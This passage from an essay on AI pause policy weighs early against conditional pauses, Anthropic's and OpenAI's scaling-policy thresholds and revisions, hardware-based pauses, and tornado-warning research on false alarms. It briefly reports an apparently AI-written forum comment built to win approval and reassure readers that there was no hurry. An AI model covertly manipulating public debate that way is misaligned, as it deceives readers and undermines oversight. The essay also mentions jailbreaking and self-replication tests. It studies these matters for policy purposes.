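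PauseAI relies on advice from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. When a deadline is uncertain, he recommends acting as if it will be the earliest one possible. PauseAI thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe soon is already high enough to justify pausing now.

Suppose dangerous AI could arrive in one year or in ten. If it is one year away, a pause now could prevent a catastrophe. If it is ten years away, the same pause might make people lose up to nine years of benefits from better AI, a large but survivable loss. Now suppose the public would tolerate only one pause, of at most two years. If the danger were ten years away, pausing now would use up that one pause long before it could help. Russell's advice works best when acting early leaves people free to act again, so it does not answer Shulman's argument.

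PauseAI tries to avoid the problem by asking for an indefinite pause. Development would resume only after broad technical and democratic agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. Like the long pause that Elmore favours, this would work only if governments and voters supported it for as long as the research took.

An early pause would also leave a margin for error, PauseAI argues, in case a bad actor or an unexpected improvement in algorithms pushed capabilities forward. A commenter on Grace's post considered this the best reason to pause soon, because the further AI is from dangerous capabilities when a pause begins, the more time governments have to catch someone who breaks it.

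### The risk of stopping too much

People who worry about a clumsy pause often worry about overregulation in general. Grace considers the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. She adds that mistaken regulation will very often slow AI unintentionally, which she regards as a minor error. Her argument seems right for a rule that slows every developer equally, but it does not cover a national ban that shifts the lead abroad or a treaty that careful states obey and others break, since those mistakes could make a catastrophe more likely.

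She also thinks humanity is unlikely to stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people will probably want it too.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees. On this account, huge and growing investment drives recent AI progress, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, and only the steady improvement of computer chips would continue. A commenter on Grace's June post expected regulators to be the obstacle instead. Citing nuclear power, they argued that an agency whose only incentive is to prevent harm will never let a technology resume.

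Investors who left during a pause might return once it ended, especially if better chips had made training cheaper by then. The concern about regulators is harder to dismiss, because an agency could remain cautious long after investors became confident again. But a pause that nobody can end would not take away the chance of a later one, since it would still be in force. Anyone who opposes a particular early pause needs to say whether they expect it to end too soon or last too long.

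### When to ask

Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks the debate about timing doesn't matter in practice. She argues that campaigners have to start asking now to get a pause at any time, and that they can't reliably time a demand. In her view, campaigning creates political capital, because the idea of a pause becomes more popular as people grow familiar with it. She expects warning shots to help mainly if people already know of a pause as a way to prevent them.

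Elmore made part of this case in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Someone had guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists (roughly, the community around LessWrong) would oppose a pause, and gave Shulman as an example. The informal *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found instead that rationalists leaned towards a global pause now or soon. Elmore replied that Shulman had recently messaged her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses would be bad.

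David Denkenberger, who researches how people could survive global catastrophes, replied that society might get only one chance at a pause. He thought using it now would be worse than using it when AI was making AI development ten times faster. He saw a case for building the field and drafting legislation now, and for asking governments to pause when some trigger was reached. But he warned that an early demand could alienate people who might have supported a pause later.

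Elmore called the claim about one shot "asinine". In her view, only the AI industry and effective altruists disliked the idea of pausing, and they were threatening to withdraw support that campaigners had never had. Her answer works for people who would never have supported a pause. Denkenberger's warning concerns people who are still undecided, such as a legislator who might back a pause after a serious incident but has already dismissed the idea as extreme. Neither offered evidence of how many such people there are.

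In another discussion of Elmore's views, someone quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who cited studies of US presidents. The studies found that presidents who get laws through Congress have more success and higher approval later, whereas a simple model of political capital would predict less. This supports Grace's view that a successful pause would help the next one. It gives less support to demanding a pause and failing to get it, because the finding is about presidents who succeeded.

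Another argument in that discussion is that a pause is less likely to come too early because governments are very unlikely to pause AI unless the issue becomes much more prominent, and by then the critical moment will probably have come. Campaigning now would therefore mostly prepare for a later pause. However, AI could become a leading political issue for reasons unrelated to its most dangerous capabilities. Anger about data centres, for example, could lead to a pause that Shulman would consider too early.

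Some campaigners who want a pause as soon as possible already ask companies for something weaker, a commitment to pause if others do too. In a comment on Grace's post, one of them invited readers to a July march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where more than 110 people would ask the companies' leaders for this commitment. The commenter credited earlier protests with helping to prompt similar statements. After one protest, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other companies verifiably did so. But the commenter kept some of the evidence private, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protests contributed.

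### Why a pause might get harder

People who would wait for more capable AI before pausing usually argue that a pause would be more useful then. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that it would also be harder to achieve then. He calls AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. In the break-even model's terms, he thinks the chance of a late pause is low even if nobody pauses early.

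He first argues that human-level AI would be so valuable that developers would be intensely tempted to continue, and industry lobbyists would fight hard to let them. PauseAI also expects more investment to pay for more lobbying. Charlie Guthmann, a commenter on Dickens's post, asked how a stock-market listing would affect the difficulty of pausing. A listing might give many more investors a financial reason to oppose a pause.

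Enforcement might also become harder. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and Dickens expects it to be better at capabilities work because progress there is easier to measure. If one person with the latest model can do the work of a team of specialists, inspectors will find it harder to catch secret research. Training a frontier model would still need chips, electricity and buildings on a scale that PauseAI considers hard to hide. The greater danger is that small groups would discover better algorithms, and PauseAI concedes that governments would find software harder to trace than hardware.

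Dickens's next argument is mainly about the plan for careful developers to stay ahead and pause alone at the last minute. Scott Alexander now defends a version of this plan as a fallback. He still supports a global pause, as Zvi makes clear in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but he thinks one probably won't happen and opposes telling careful companies to stop alone. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback amounts to an ordinary race, in which each side speeds up because it considers itself the good one.

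Dickens doubts that the leading company would stop when it needed to. Continuing might kill everyone, but stopping would certainly lose the company profits, and a rival might cause the catastrophe anyway. He thinks this pressure would bias the company's beliefs in favour of continuing. OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports him. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, which shows that a leading developer is sometimes willing to stop briefly. But OpenAI released Astra after testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe.

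Finally, cheap AI workers that companies could copy without limit might change society so much that today's plans would no longer work. Angela Richardson argued in a comment on Grace's post that lobbying for a pause will be much harder once AI can flood the internet with persuasive articles against one. Another user replied with what appeared to be an AI-written comment, designed to win approval on LessWrong while reassuring casual readers that there was no hurry.

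Dickens acknowledges that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public may come to dislike it so strongly that support for a pause outweighs the financial incentive to continue. He hopes this will happen but doesn't think it is a reason to wait. Workers who lose their jobs might also want limits on how employers use existing AI, which a pause in training would not provide. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones.

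### What has to start now

Some of these arguments support a pause only if developers stop training soon, but others apply equally well if campaigners and governments spend the next few years preparing for a stop.

| Argument | What it supports now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping takes years | Preparing | Governments can draft laws and negotiate while training continues |
| A first pause leaves machinery behind | Preparing | Officials can build and test much of it without a pause |
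| A first pause proves that pausing is possible | Pausing | People need to see a real stop, and a bad one could discourage them |
| Success would rouse the public | Pausing, or winning a smaller restriction | People who feel powerless need to see some policy work |
| Familiarity raises support | Campaigning | The idea can spread even if no pause follows soon |
| People may recognise the danger too late | Pausing | Plans for a future stop give no protection from a model already in training |
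| Stopping too little is worse than stopping too much | Pausing, if rivals also stop | A one-sided pause could raise the risk |
| Pausing gets harder near human level | Pausing, if there is still time | The advantage is lost if a pause takes too long to arrange |

Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the earliest possible pause might come only at human-level AI, because campaigners need time to win political support and governments need time to work out their policies. If so, people who want to pause now and people who want to pause at human level could do much the same work until then. They would still disagree about whether to pause if an incident gave governments a chance to do so sooner.

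## The case for preparing now and stopping at a threshold

People who disagree about when to pause could still agree in advance on what should trigger one. Supporters of a conditional pause want governments and companies to build the systems needed to carry it out now, while developers keep training new models. After a pause, developers could resume once they showed that the risk was under control.

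Like Shulman, supporters of this plan in the 2023 pause debate wanted to save a pause for stronger models, because alignment researchers would learn more from them. They expected evidence of danger to build up by then, so the public would accept a longer pause than it would have in 2023. Regulators would also learn from how people used and misused each new model. Because the rule would apply only to future systems, no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

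They admitted that a conditional pause is harder to explain than a plain one and easier for companies to game. A model might also become dangerous without reaching the threshold, so they suggested setting it low. For example, a developer might have to stop once its AI could complete ten tasks from a test of its ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A low threshold reduces the chance of missing the danger, but it also triggers the pause earlier, when fewer people will think it necessary.

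### How a condition saves political capital

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies, made the political case for them in 2023. A company that adopts such a policy makes if-then commitments: if its models reach a certain capability, it will have certain safeguards in place or stop. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

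Karnofsky doubted that anyone could build a large coalition for an immediate pause. Some people find the dangers far-fetched, and some expect safety research to keep up with help from more advanced models. Others see some risk but care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He thought all three groups could support a rule that developers stop under certain conditions.

Sceptics can support a promise to pause AI at a danger threshold because they don't expect AI to reach it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 2% chance that it ever will. The promise is then unlikely to lead to a pause, and the legislator would want one if the danger did appear. Someone who puts the chance at 80% can support the same promise because they expect to need it. But the promise saves political capital only if people trust the test for the threshold. If the legislator also sees a 20% chance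 that a harmless model will trigger the pause, the total chance of a pause rises from 2% to 22%.

Karnofsky thought it mattered more to agree that a pause needs preparation than to get its conditions right, because people could revise the conditions later. He wanted governments to treat company policies as a minimum, and wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than those policies.

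### A partial pause and the race after it

Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI at once, under global regulation of AI training, new algorithms and the production of advanced chips. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced AI on something like the path they were following.

Karnofsky feared that campaigning for a full pause would produce a partial one instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or regulators might ban large training runs but let companies keep making chips and improving algorithms. After the ban ended, the extra chips and better algorithms could make AI advance much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race could be more intense. He imagined the ban ending because its wording didn't cover a new training method, because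 of attractive but inadequate safety measures, or because its advocates seemed to have "cried wolf".

In that last case, the quiet period would discredit the advocates through the false-alarm effect. It would also leave developers with better chips and algorithms for the race that followed.

Karnofsky illustrated his worry with two imaginary pauses. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could convincingly limit the risks, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to reverse it. Both could begin on the same day, so he objected to pauses that lack support or leave large gaps, not to early pauses as such. He stressed that he had little confidence in either judgement.

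### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, promising to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build more capable systems outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures they required (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could replicate itself.

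Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning when a model was still a sixfold increase below the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then go through another fourfold increase before the next test and still be below that level.

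If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It might decide the test had been too cautious and write a new one. If the danger was real, training would stay on hold until the next level's safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

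Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's scaling policy. The 2025 edition of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had changed many of the details by then, according to the changelog in the July 2026 edition.

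| Date | What Anthropic changed | Likely effect on the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Made early signs of self-replication a reason for more tests instead of an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards | Lower |
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research | Higher |
| October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold margin and tested every six months instead of every three | Lower, unless the less frequent tests were much better |
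| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Lower |
| May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what Level 3 security had to prevent | Lower |

Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It had relaxed the security standard earlier that month. It reasoned that an attacker was more likely to get an unguarded model by jailbreaking it (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions) than through theft by an employee. That may be correct, but Anthropic was deciding the standard's requirements just as it had to meet them.

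### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which removed the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The new version argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the pledge before having to pause while its rivals continued.

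Shulman and Bostrom had already warned that a careful developer could lose its lead. The other problems that Anthropic (2026) described are more damaging to the idea of a conditional pause. The company found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

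Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, pushed for the new policy and led its development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that more than nine months after activating the Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor persuade others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that slowed down alone during that period would "mostly be seen as crying wolf".

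In 2023 Karnofsky worried that an early pause would make its advocates look as if they had raised a false alarm. Conditional pauses seemed to avoid this problem because nobody would have to stop until the danger appeared. His experience at Anthropic suggests that a company will reach a cautious threshold before sceptics can see the danger. Sceptics who sincerely agreed to the principle of a conditional pause may still think the company is stopping for nothing. The condition would have postponed the argument about whether to pause until stopping means giving up more.

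The pledge also put pressure on the people judging the test results. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky expected to hurt the company badly for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can rely less on a company's judgment of its own models when the consequences of a result are harsher.

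Models were also getting closer to the higher thresholds. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross still higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the matching safeguards in that time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years.

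Under version 3.0, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it needs to catch up with their safeguards. Bostrom puts the gap between leading developers at a few months at most, so Anthropic may never be sure enough of its lead to act on the first promise. The second resembles the commitment some campaigners now ask for, to pause if rivals do. Since April, Anthropic has also said it may pause in other circumstances.

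Critics were more concerned about the loss of preparation. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the mechanism for keeping Anthropic physically able to pause was gone, and worried that the company might not be prepared to pause if it needed to. A company that decides case by case whether to pause still needs cash reserves and contracts that allow for delay, so there was good reason to keep that part of the 2023 policy even without the pledge.

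The old policy did produce some safeguards. Karnofsky believes the pressure to meet Level 3 made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, because people in many departments had to work towards a public goal. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable, while the requirements for later levels were too far out of reach to give employees much to work towards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

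### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and must also have them during development at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under the version published in April 2025, OpenAI would halt further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

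A clause in the same version allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. These limits make the clause narrower than Anthropic's later change, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

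On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full capabilities to a small group of testers.

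The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires a halt at Critical, the highest level of danger it defines, only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore reach that level and release the model without necessarily breaking its rules, though anyone who had understood the framework as a promise to stop at Critical could feel misled. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had also said it would rewrite those rules. Reaching the threshold coincided with tighter controls, a partial stop and restrictions on the released model, but it did not lead to anything like the long halt envisioned by people who want to save a pause for the critical moment.

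### Building the means to stop first

Several proposals from 2026 focus on making a pause possible and leave the decision to pause for later. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, asked for tools to slow AI development. People can support this request without believing that AI is dangerous now or ever will be. Karnofsky saw the same advantage in if-then commitments, but unlike them, a request for tools does not depend on a company keeping a promise that goes against its interests.

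In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of progress with each other, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could relieve the pressure that Karnofsky described, because someone with less to lose from a bad result would see the evidence. They could also become part of a system for pausing AI development, though Amodei rejects a pause. But evaluators who can only report what they see cannot stop a training run, and a company that invited them in voluntarily might be free to send them away.

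A proposal published in October would pause AI training by controlling hardware. Three of its authors, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described this "hardwired pause" in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. States would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips for inference, the running of finished models, if their design made them impractical for training, for example by building an approved model's structure and weights into the chip. Older chips would gradually go out of use, and people could keep benefiting from existing AI while training was paused. The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

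The plan takes advantage of the small number of suppliers in the chip industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Secretly training a model far beyond Astra would require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the developer would have to disguise the work as something else, such as running a commercial AI service.

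A hardwired pause would avoid one danger of Karnofsky's partial pause, because companies would not be stockpiling training chips for the day it ended, though better algorithms could still accumulate. A hardwired pause might also win political support more easily than a ban on making AI chips. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2023 essay argued that a long pause covering hardware would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the lost jobs and falling stock market. Chip companies would lose less under a hardwired pause if they could switch to inference-only products.

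The plan would be a weak emergency brake because it works slowly. Companies can keep training new models on the chips they already own until those chips go out of use, and the authors accept that states might need a thorough census of existing stocks. A government that waited for a threshold and then stopped chip production would still need another way to stop training runs in progress. This is a reason to start the census and factory monitoring well before anyone expects to use them.

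The paper recognises that a state might be tempted to cheat, but argues that because states will deal with each other many times, what a state gains by cheating now may be worth less than the cooperation it loses later. Monitoring makes this more likely by increasing the chance that others will notice. The argument is weaker if the first state to build superintelligence could gain such an advantage that it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. A government that believed this would not be deterred by the prospect of losing cooperation later.

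### Who gets to rewrite a threshold

The main objection to stopping at a threshold is that people rewrite thresholds when they reach them. Anthropic has changed the wording of two since February 2026. One originally covered AI that could significantly help moderately resourced teams, with expert backing, to make chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May, Anthropic changed it to cover AI that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The new version is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons only as damaging as COVID-19. But a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing a specialist could have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

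Deciding whether a model has crossed the new line is also hard. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The other threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. In February, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the July wording, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's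 example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold combined gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' worth, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic decided in July that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but the overall rate of progress stayed constant or fell. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. Someone worried about losing human control could answer that AI would already be doing most of the work. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

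These revisions look less self-serving than they would have under the old policy, because crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic still has some incentive to define the research threshold narrowly, since a highly capable model triggers outside review and the company's remaining promises to delay. But it kept struggling with the definitions after removing the most burdensome consequence, which suggests that they would be hard to write even for someone with nothing to gain.

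Supporters of conditional pauses reply that a law or treaty could bind companies where their own policies do not. It would also apply to rivals, so a careful developer would not fall behind by obeying, and a company's board could not vote to change it. So far, legislators have required much less. Company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic says the resulting rules require companies to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky doesn't think governments have come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances.

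He has also found that governments are much more willing to require what companies already do. If so, a company that drops its pledge makes a law requiring the same thing less likely. Karnofsky accepts that regulators may now dismiss the industry's safety recommendations as empty talk. He thinks they may equally conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies, and that both conclusions are mostly true.

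A law would still have to specify what happens when test results are ambiguous. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry would require developers to show that their models are safe, with third parties judging whether the argument is good enough. An ambiguous result would then stop development, whereas it would let development continue if regulators had to prove danger. A sceptic who agreed to a conditional pause because it would require no sacrifice unless the danger appeared probably assumed that regulators would have to prove the danger. That sceptic may oppose making developers prove safety almost as strongly as an immediate pause.

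## Whether warnings that are not borne out cost credibility

The false-alarm effect requires listeners to notice that nothing visible followed a warning, decide that the warner is less accurate than they had thought, and therefore give the next warning less weight. Bostrom and Karnofsky both feared this. But listeners may never notice that a warning failed, or may think it was reasonable anyway. Some may lose faith in the warner and still take precautions for other reasons.

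### What a quiet year proves

Suppose a scientist says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this year, and a sceptic says there is practically none. A listener who has no idea which of them is right gives each a 50% chance. The year then passes quietly. The sceptic was almost certain that it would, but the scientist also thought it 90% likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the scientist is right:

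(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

The listener's confidence in the scientist should therefore fall from 50% to 47%. If the scientist repeats the warning every year and nothing happens, that confidence should fall to 37% after five years and 26% after ten. It would take 21 years to fall below 10%.

Now suppose the listener hears "a 10% chance" as "this will probably happen", and remembers the scientist claiming 90%. A single quiet year then cuts the listener's confidence from 50% to 9%, about as much as 22 quiet years should have. The listener's reasoning is correct, but it starts from a claim the scientist never made. This is an easy mistake, because headlines and slogans rarely have room for a probability.

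Listeners may also blame the person who gave the warning for the cost of preparing. A politician who pays for precautions against a danger that never arrives can look foolish to voters who judge by results, even if the risk really was 10% and the precautions were a good bet at the time.

If a pause would have prevented the catastrophe, a quiet year no longer provides even weak evidence for the sceptic, because the scientist expects one too. The listener should stay at 50%, but people often credit the sceptic. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed at the start of 2000. When very little went wrong, many people remembered the affair as a panic. People could remember a successful early pause the same way.

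Most warnings about AI give no annual figure. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so the absence of such AI cannot prove him wrong before 2043. Warnings about what superhuman AI would do are even harder to test, because someone would have to build it first. It would be unfair to criticize a careful warner before the prediction can be tested, but a mistaken one could go uncorrected for decades, so listeners have some reason to be suspicious. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit it, so anyone who looks back over such warnings will find that none has come true.

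### Whether people notice false alarms

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms make people trust later warnings less, and they have thousands of past warnings to study. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when this happens, so people have to form their own impressions of how often it does.

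People greatly underestimate how often warnings are false. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone shortly after 17 episodes of severe weather. They asked how often false alarms happened locally, on a scale from 1 to 10. About 65% of people answered only 1 or 2, although more than half the warnings in most of these areas had been false.

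For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states. Respondents who gave a percentage estimated, on average, that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, while the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. People in counties with higher false alarm rates did not give higher estimates.

Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that happened not to come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said the forecasters had lied. People who think like the first group may forgive an AI researcher who gave sound reasons for a warning and was wrong. People who think like the second may be less likely to put the error down to bad luck.

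### Whether people stop taking precautions

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that tornadoes caused 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to shelter. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms, as he explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

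Deaths are indirect evidence, because the economists did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues asked people how they had responded to warnings. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds that someone took any protective action by about 18%, and the odds that they took shelter by about 39%.

But people who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that people notice false alarms and lose trust. People might instead pick up a relaxed attitude from neighbours without counting false alarms, or the counties might have differed in some other way. After each storm the team called people in a single county, who all had the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews allow a comparison of only 17 places. Only 11% of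 the households the team tried to reach took part, and the researchers urge significant caution.

Lim and colleagues found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took action. Chance alone does not easily explain why this result differs from Trainor's. If the margins of error in Lim's surveys are right, a ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio lowers the odds of acting by about 6% at most, which is a third of Trainor's estimate.

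Memory may explain some of the difference. Trainor's team called people within about a month of a storm, while Lim's respondents may have been recalling much older storms. People may also prefer to remember acting sensibly. In addition, about 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left less variation to study.

People in Lim's surveys who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Many reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not appear. These answers are weak evidence of how people will behave, but they suggest that a false alarm need not make people angry.

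### Losing trust in officials but still leaving

Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden than sheltering from a tornado for a few minutes, so it may be a better comparison for a pause. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes how the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people's responses by interviewing 271 residents of two coastal towns, beginning less than two weeks after Fran.

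About 42% of these residents evacuated for Bertha, and 60% evacuated for Fran. The first false alarm may still have kept some people home, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more might have left if Bertha had never happened. But 76% made the same choice both times. Asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would stay, and most of them had stayed for both earlier storms. Only a few of those who would stay blamed false alarms, while more thought their homes were safe.

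Officials seem to have lost more credibility than their advice did. Dow reported a significant fall in the credibility of government officials, and residents were more likely to name the Weather Channel than the governor's office as their most reliable source. Among people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. But the interviews all took place after the second storm, so they could not measure how much people trusted officials before the first.

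If this pattern applied to AI, a failed warning could discredit the person who gave it without making people less willing to act on the danger, though they would want to hear about it from someone else. That loss of credibility would be serious for a campaign group that hopes to lead the call for a later halt, but it might matter much less for the chance of a halt, provided other trusted people were ready to make the case.

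### False alarms in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to pay to salt a town's roads before a cold night or risk ice. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computerised aid, and some received more false alarms than others.

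The experiment had 354 participants, according to PR Newswire's press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but only moderately. Lim and colleagues add that lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. People were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability.

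In a similar game run by other researchers, unqualified advice to take precautions suffered more from false alarms because it sounded too certain. Advice that combined a recommendation with a probability kept most of the advantages of both. This fits the arithmetic above, since someone told that the chance of ice is 30% has less reason to feel misled by a dry road.

The reaction can be much stronger when a real warning system fails repeatedly. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, an emergency alarm has gone off by mistake so many times that residents no longer respond. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that nobody else has come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably wrong. These alarms sounded when there was no danger, and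 a committed sceptic sees the warnings about AI the same way.

### How far weather resembles AI

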